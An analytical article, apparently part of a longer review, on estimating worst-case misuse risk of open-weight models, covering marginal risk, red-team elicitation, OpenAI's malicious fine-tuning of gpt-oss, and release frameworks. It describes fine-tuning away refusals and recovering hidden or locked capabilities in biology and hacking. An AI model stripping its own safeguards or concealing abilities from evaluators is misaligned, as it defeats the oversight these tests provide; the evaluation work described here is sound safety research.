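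The difficulty of eliciting a latent ability depends on the field. A computer can grade thousands of attempts at a program by running them. Grading a laboratory protocol requires carrying out the experiment or asking an expert, and both are slow and expensive. This suggests that latent hacking ability would be easier to elicit than latent laboratory skill, even in a model that had both equally.

An attacker who lacks examples may be able to have a stronger model write them, or to bring out the dangerous ability by training on harmless work in the same field. Neither method is certain to work, as the UK AI Security Institute's mixed results with Cedar and Oak showed. The model may also lack the ability, like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. The claim that dangerous abilities are latent and easy to elicit is therefore not a general law, and has to be tested for each model and field.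 But developers still have a reason to test further if some models might have such abilities and a test on the released version can't reveal which.

A more serious objection is that a model can answer questions about laboratory work without being much help to someone doing it. A novice may misread good instructions, contaminate a sample or fail to notice that a step has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomized trial of 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that represented the practical side of a dangerous project.

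The main measure was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of people managed with language models and 6.6% without them. The models therefore gave no detectable advantage. This is the best direct evidence that a model with high scores on biology tests does not necessarily make novices competent in the laboratory.

But those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a substantial effect. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better, which would nearly double the success rate. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4,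 with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with the models having reduced success somewhat, had no effect, or increased it substantially.

The trial also covered only novices and used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. Its results suggest that $H(w',a)$ can be small for a novice even when the model does well on written tests. They provide no estimate for an attacker who is a trained biologist and needs help with one difficult step.

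Hacking differs from biology because the model itself can do much of the work on a computer. The researchers who got into OpenAI accounts were experienced, and if their estimate is right, a model saved them months. Worst-case risk should therefore be estimated separately for hacking and biology.

### Worst-case risk and marginal risk

Keeping a model private achieves little if anyone can get the same dangerous help it could give after retraining from another model or a library book. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that decisions about open models should depend on marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had not made this comparison properly.

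Marginal risk doesn't have to replace the worst-case test, because one can calculate it from worst cases:

$$\Delta(w) = R_{\text{worst}}(\text{with } w) - R_{\text{worst}}(\text{without } w)$$

If the best existing open model scores 58 after retraining and the new one scores 60, the release adds 2 points. The comparison is fair only if testers put the same effort into both models. If they retrain the new model but test the old one as released, they will probably overstate what the new one adds. A hosted model with the same ability is an imperfect baseline, because its provider may later block the dangerous use, while copies of an open model remain available.

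A rule based only on marginal risk can fail over a series of releases. Suppose the best available version scores 45, experts consider anything above 60 unacceptable, and developers may release any model that adds no more than 3 points to the best available score. If each release adds 3 points, the fifth reaches 60 and the sixth reaches 63, even though every developer followed the rule.

Concordia AI and Z.AI warn about this accumulation and advise developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change. However, one cautious developer can't solve the problem. If the others would release their models anyway, that developer is right that holding back prevents little harm. The total keeps growing because every developer makes the same marginal calculation. Developers could prevent this by setting a shared upper limit, or by comparing new models with those available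 on a fixed date instead of with the latest release, but developers in several countries would have to agree to it.

An absolute limit used alone has the opposite weakness, since it would block a model that adds nothing new. Using both figures is more sensible. The worst-case score estimates how dangerous the available models have become, and the marginal score estimates how much of that danger is due to the latest release.

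The same score can also mean more harm in one society than in another. Concordia AI and Z.AI include society's resilience in their risk thresholds, along with the model's capability, the likely attackers and the conditions of use. A model that helps people plan an attack is less dangerous where DNA synthesis companies must screen orders, or where software owners patch flaws quickly. By this reasoning, a model could be too risky to release today but acceptable once defences improve, though a release that comes too early can't be undone.

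### Why the worst case grows after release

The worst case changes with time, even though the published weights don't. Let $M_t(w,a)$ be the set of versions that an attacker with a given budget could make at time $t$. As methods improve and computing gets cheaper, this set grows, and the old versions remain in it:

$$M_t(w,a) \subseteq M_{t+1}(w,a)$$

The highest score this attacker can reach from the weights therefore never falls, but the possible harm can, for example if software companies fix the flaws the model could exploit. An old model becomes more dangerous if elicitation improves faster than defence, and less dangerous if it improves more slowly.

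Cheaper computing alone could let many more people afford a given training run. If the price halved every year, a run that cost $1 million at release would cost $125,000 after three years and about $31,000 after five.

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), an early study of better methods by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, reviewed improvements that developers can add to a finished model. These included training it to use a web browser, having it generate several answers and choose the best, and running it inside a program that manages a longer task. The study compared the methods by estimating how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. Most were equivalent to at least a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.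 The estimates came from published results on a variety of tests rather than new experiments, and the models are now old.

A more recent example comes from competition mathematics. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and the following year Ye and colleagues greatly improved it by fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Some of those solutions came from DeepSeek R1, which was not publicly released until January 2025, so even the most skilled tester in September 2024 would not have had them. Each new stronger model, open or closed, can provide better training data for weights that are already public.

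Leaked know-how could have a similar effect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. A company can lock away the file containing its weights, but this knowledge is spread over code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it. RAND lists 44 ways to steal it. Somebody who learned a company's training methods might be able to apply them to an open model without ever obtaining the company's weights.

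The growth has limits. Once attackers have brought out everything latent in the weights, any further gain requires teaching the model new capabilities, which usually takes more data. And if a newer open model is better at everything, attackers will presumably switch to it, so improvements to the old one will add little to the total risk. But if developers stop releasing stronger models because of the danger, the older weights would remain the best that attackers could get.

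A test before release therefore gives only a lower bound on what attackers may eventually achieve, so developers need to leave some margin for later progress. Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted model would. They also recommend retesting after any material change in training methods, tools or mode of release. Developers can't recall weights that are already public, but a retest can still warn the people responsible for defences.

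### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The gap between the best closed models and the best open ones determines how much warning defenders get. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability in January and open models are nine months behind, defenders have until about October to prepare for an open model with the same ability.

Casper and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that put the gap at 6 to 12 months. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated an average of about three months on its general index of capabilities. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for late 2026, because a single strong release can change the gap within days.

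A general index may also be a poor measure of warning time for dangerous abilities. The gap between closed and open models could be longer in biology if open developers filter their training data, or shorter in hacking if they specialise in programming. Such comparisons also usually test models as released, which leaves out any gains from further fine-tuning. Suppose open models match a closed model's score of 70 nine months after its release. If an open model scores 60 after five months and fine-tuning adds 10 points, an attacker could reach 70 four months earlier than the published gap suggests.

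### What a strict rule would cost

A rule forbidding the release of any model with a bad worst case would have drawbacks, because the worst case doesn't reflect how likely the harm is or how much good the model does. The rule would reduce opportunities for misuse, but it would also reduce research on making models safer. Many of the experiments described so far needed open weights. Without them, Greenblatt and colleagues could not have locked and unlocked DeepSeek's models, and Prakash and colleagues could not have traced a circuit inside Llama.

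Concordia AI and Z.AI list other benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to an outside company, and speakers of a language that commercial developers neglect can fine-tune a model for it. Security teams can adapt models on their own machines instead of depending on a few providers. Open weights also spread control over AI beyond a few rich companies and countries. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in making this case, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also accepts that the benefits may outweigh the additional risk.

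The worst-case argument is strongest for models whose abilities could contribute to very large harms. It gives little reason to restrict a small model that remains far behind existing tools after retraining. For models in between, one option is to release the model in stages rather than publish the weights immediately or keep them secret for good. Concordia AI and Z.AI describe such a release for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings, more people then got access through a hosted service, and the weights became public only after the safety evaluations were complete. A staged release gives the developer time to find dangerous abilities while it can still hold the weights back, provided the evaluations include retrained versions of the model.

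## Estimating the worst case by fine-tuning the model first

A developer can estimate how dangerous a model would be after fine-tuning by fine-tuning it before anyone else can. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, fine-tunes the model to be as capable as possible at a dangerous task and then measures how well it performs. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this *human-bounding elicitation*, because the aim is to find a limit on what human attackers could do with the model.

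The red team's result is a limit only for a particular attacker. Let $S_r$ be the score the red team reaches, $S_a$ the best score the attacker could reach, and $S_{\max}(w)$ the best score anybody could ever reach from the weights $w$. The developer wants to be able to say that

$$S_a \le S_r \le S_{\max}(w).$$

The second inequality always holds, apart from noise in the test, because the red team's model is a version that somebody could make. The first holds only if the red team is at least as good as the attacker at eliciting the ability. The same score can therefore be an upper bound on what a lone criminal could achieve and a lower bound on what a state laboratory could achieve.

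We can judge whether the first inequality holds by comparing the people and resources on each side. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team with 100 full-time contractors. They would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to use the model, and each would likely be more skilled. The team can't match the whole machine-learning research community, but it can read everything that community publishes, so it keeps up with lone attackers who read the same papers.

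This comparison covers only the methods available at the time of the test. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could approximate everything the research community will later invent, and suggests forecasting improvements in methods and repeating the test as they change. Repeating the test helps most while the weights stay on the developer's own servers, because the developer can still respond to a bad result.

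Fine-tuning also improves only one part of a risk assessment, which is eliciting the model's best performance. As Redwood Research describes it, an evaluator chooses a measure of the risk, builds a substitute task that resembles it, elicits the model's best performance on the substitute, and extrapolates from that score to the risk. Even if the elicitation is perfect, the estimate can still be misleading if the substitute is poor, as written biology tests may be for laboratory skill.

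### Adding a safety margin

A red team can fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. Redwood Research points out that a model may do better with its own strategies than by imitating people, and that good demonstrations are expensive, so a team may have too few. Redwood allows for imprecise elicitation with a safety margin but does not say how large the margin should be.

The experiments on password-locked models suggest one way to calculate it. Take Model B from the invented example in the previous section, which scored 25 as released and 48 after a million dollars' worth of retraining, against a limit of 60. If the red team recovered only a share $f$ of the gain that a capable attacker could get with current methods, the attacker's score would be

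$$S_a = 25 + \frac{48-25}{f}.$$

If $f$ is 80%, the attacker reaches about 54, which is still under the limit, but if $f$ is 60%, the attacker reaches about 63, which is over it. The developer can release the model only if it has good reason to think that the red team recovered at least 66% of the gain.

$f$ is hard to know for a real model. In Le and colleagues' locked models, fine-tuning recovered anywhere from less than a fifth to nearly all of the hidden performance. If fine-tuning could recover as little from a new model as it did in the worst of those cases, no practical margin would be large enough.

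The estimate also needs an allowance for later progress. If $f$ is 80% and better methods add two points a year, Model B would cross the limit a little over three years after release. A company that hosts the model can retest it every year and use a small allowance. A company that publishes the weights has to allow in advance for progress over the whole period in which people might still use them.

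### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss before it published the weights in August 2025, using a method it called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with specialised data, a seven-figure computing budget, strong technical skills and good software for reinforcement learning. Their red team was probably stronger than this attacker in one respect, because it used the same training system and the most effective reinforcement learning methods that OpenAI had for its own reasoning models. Some of the biology data also took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have.

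OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The red team left out the third because the model was not close to the level of concern and a little fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that. The framework defines a High level in each area. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" in creating known biological threats, which means real help beyond what they could get otherwise.

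Wallace and colleagues worked with a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release. They first made a version that almost never refused, and found that it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

### Biology: fewer refusals and a web browser

For biology, the red team used reinforcement learning on a mixture of public and internal question sets, and gave the model a web browser during training and testing. The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts, OpenAI's private reasoning model o3, and three open models (DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking). This version of o3 did not refuse requests, so it represented what an attacker might get by tricking a hosted model.

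| Internal test | Expert level | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with all three open models |
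| TroubleshootingBench, explaining why an experiment failed | 80th percentile of 12 specialists | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the open models |

The released model scored zero on the written answers because it refused to reply. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from access to a browser, though some came from greater ability in the subject. Taking the most common answer from several independent copies of the model did not improve results further.

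The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on three of the four tests OpenAI ran itself. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The study also contains some evidence about pretraining data. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and had separately roughly halved the weight of several general biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a private OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut. The two models were about equally good on general tests and, after the same training against refusals, about equally good at biology, so halving the data seems to have made little difference.

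This is weak evidence that filtering does not work, though Wallace and colleagues present it as a result about filtering and Casper and colleagues cite it as a case where filtering failed. If twenty documents explain a fact and a developer removes ten of them, the model can still learn it from the rest, whereas the filters in *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove every relevant document. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affect their performance on biology. The comparison does not show what would happen if an attacker trained gpt-oss on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed.

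### Hacking: 264 exercises and no clear gain

For hacking, the red team used capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They trained the model on 264 challenges from school and university competitions and an unclassified set, and kept professional-level ones for the final test. The model could use a command line with standard security tools and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

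The fine-tuned model solved slightly more of the professional challenges than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored no higher than o3. On five simulated networks, where the model had to chain many steps into a complete attack, all the models, including o3, scored zero without hints.

Removing refusals and giving the model a browser had both helped in biology, but neither helped on the hacking tests. The original model never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

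The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions by an early version of o3, and had the model generate several possible next steps and choose the best. None of these additions improved results by more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker using a private machine to search published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would probably be noticed long before then.

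### Why so much effort gained so little

Ye and colleagues more than tripled Qwen's score on competition mathematics with 817 worked solutions. OpenAI had far more computing power and expertise, but could not clearly improve gpt-oss at hacking. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had already elicited most of the model's latent capabilities before the study, through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. Wallace and colleagues did not expect further training to change its general abilities much. The Qwen model had been trained as an assistant but not intensively on reasoning, so it had more to gain from a few examples.

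Refusal was the main exception. OpenAI had deliberately trained gpt-oss to refuse some things it could do, and further training removed those refusals, which raised the written biology answers from zero to above expert level. The browser, by contrast, supplies information from outside the model, so gains from using it don't show what the weights contain.

The model's failures at hacking also fit this explanation. It wasted time on commands that ran too long, mishandled its tools, ignored hints, and abandoned promising approaches too early. These weaknesses would hurt it on any long computer task, and a few hundred security exercises are unlikely to fix them when much broader training has not.

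However, a red team that did its job badly would have got the same result. If the model never solved the harder challenges during reinforcement learning, its ability to solve them could have stayed hidden. This is less likely because supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions also failed, but those solutions were for the easier challenges. OpenAI could have investigated by hiding a known hacking ability in a copy of gpt-oss, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with other models, and checking whether the same training brought it back. Without such a check, the flat scores are good evidence that little additional hacking ability was easy to elicit, but weaker evidence that the model had little hidden ability overall.

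Even if the explanation is right, it may not apply to other open models. A developer with less money for reinforcement learning may release a model with much more capability left for fine-tuning to unlock, so a reassuring result for gpt-oss doesn't remove the need to test other developers' models.

### What the red team could have missed

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. The hacking set, for instance, had many exercises on codes and ciphers but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They ran the model with simple programs, although other researchers have got better results from systems that track progress and divide a task among several copies of the model. They also did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. This omission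 might matter more in biology, where much of the danger comes from specific knowledge.

The comparison with rival models is also limited because the team fine-tuned only gpt-oss. It tested the other open models without equivalent training, apart from a commercial research tool that seemed to be based on DeepSeek R1.

Using small datasets and simple tools understates the absolute risk of gpt-oss, while leaving the rival models unmodified overstates its marginal risk. The finding that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do is therefore more reliable than the finding about how dangerous it could become.

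The assumed attacker also does not represent everyone who might retrain the model. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology company that extensively retrains the model for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. The company might have more money and better data than the attacker in the study, and anyone else could then start from its improved version. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider such cases.

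### How the comparison with o3 has aged

The conclusion about biology relied on o3 because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. But o3 was close to that threshold. According to METR, it had beaten the expert level on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A model slightly weaker than o3 could therefore also be near the threshold. In July 2025, the month before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI began to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so o3 was no longer its most dangerous model in that field.

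Models' hacking ability has changed more. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best models were still well below expert human hackers and struggled to complete complex operations. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance.

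This makes o3 much less useful for judging new models, though it doesn't make gpt-oss more capable than the red team found. In August 2025, o3 could serve both as an example of a leading model and as a reference point below the danger level. An open model released now could be well ahead of o3, far behind the best private models, and already dangerous. To judge such a model, a developer needs to say where the danger level is.

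OpenAI has not published clear criteria for a High classification. METR asked for them, and asked again after the study came out. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for setting them. Its Preparedness Framework says the decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some judgement is unavoidable when tests are only substitutes for real harm. But without seeing the thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether gpt-oss had a safety margin, or how large it was.

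The outside review improved the study in other respects. METR made 17 recommendations, limited to changes that OpenAI could complete in 14 working days, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. After the review, OpenAI trained the model on data closer to ProtocolQA and reran every model on a corrected version of the test, because an earlier version had inflated scores. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but it reports that this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI reports in the model card, the technical document released with the model, that its internal Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the tests.

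### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release. They read the documents for the most downloaded language models released between January and October 2025, one from each of ten organisations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and Z.AI. Six of the ten documents mentioned selecting or filtering training data for safety, but only OpenAI's described a test in which the developer tried to retrain the model to be harmful. Casper and colleagues note that developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

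There has been at least one exception since. In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, and a smaller version soon afterwards. Before deciding to release them, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports that the altered models gave no new help with these tasks and were comparable to open models already available. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, tested Inkling's abilities in the same areas.

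Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but from its description, the study seems narrower than OpenAI's. The company describes training the models to stop refusing, but not training them to get better at the dangerous tasks. In the invented example of Models A and B, Model A still looked safe after it was trained to stop refusing, before a few good examples doubled its score. Leaving out the second kind of training may make little difference if Inkling has had as much reinforcement learning as gpt-oss, but it could make a large difference if not.

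The conclusion is also hard to check. Thinking Machines reports that the altered models' results were comparable to those of other open models, but it gives no scores for the altered models and does not say whether it fine-tuned the others as well. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than those he had come to expect from American AI companies.

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase. A red team that uses only human-written data may fall behind an attacker who also trains on data generated by other models.

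### What frameworks and rules ask for

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step for open-weight release", and states that auditors need full access to a model's weights and internal states. It also recommends that developers consider other changes that might weaken a safeguard, such as merging the model with another, removing parts of the network, or storing the weights less precisely to save memory.

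The framework sorts releases into three zones. A model qualifies for full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and the versions people might make from it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. If the risk is tolerable only with extra protection, the developer should restrict or stage the release. If the model crosses a line the framework treats as unacceptable, such as certain levels of help with biological threats, the developer should hold it back. Models well behind the leading private ones need only simpler evaluation, which would spare small developers most of the cost.

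Concordia AI and Z.AI also advise developers to think about retraining before they build a model. They cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows as models get larger. A developer could use this to estimate the gap before choosing a model's size, while the plan is still easy to change.

No developer has to follow these recommendations. The framework's account of Z.AI's own staged release of GLM-5.3 does not mention whether the safety evaluations included a version fine-tuned for harm.

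According to a summary by Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act requires providers of open models with systemic risk to evaluate and adversarially test the models, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Anyone who modifies a model also becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That could cover METR's biology company, which would then have to assess its own version. The rule would do little about an attacker who retrains a model in secret.

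The framework is less demanding about private models, which a developer can assess "against the capability of the deployed system as the provider intends it to run", with refusals and monitoring in place. This is reasonable as long as the weights stay private, but it doesn't give the company an estimate of the harm that could result if they were stolen. The company would get that estimate by fine-tuning the model the way OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss.
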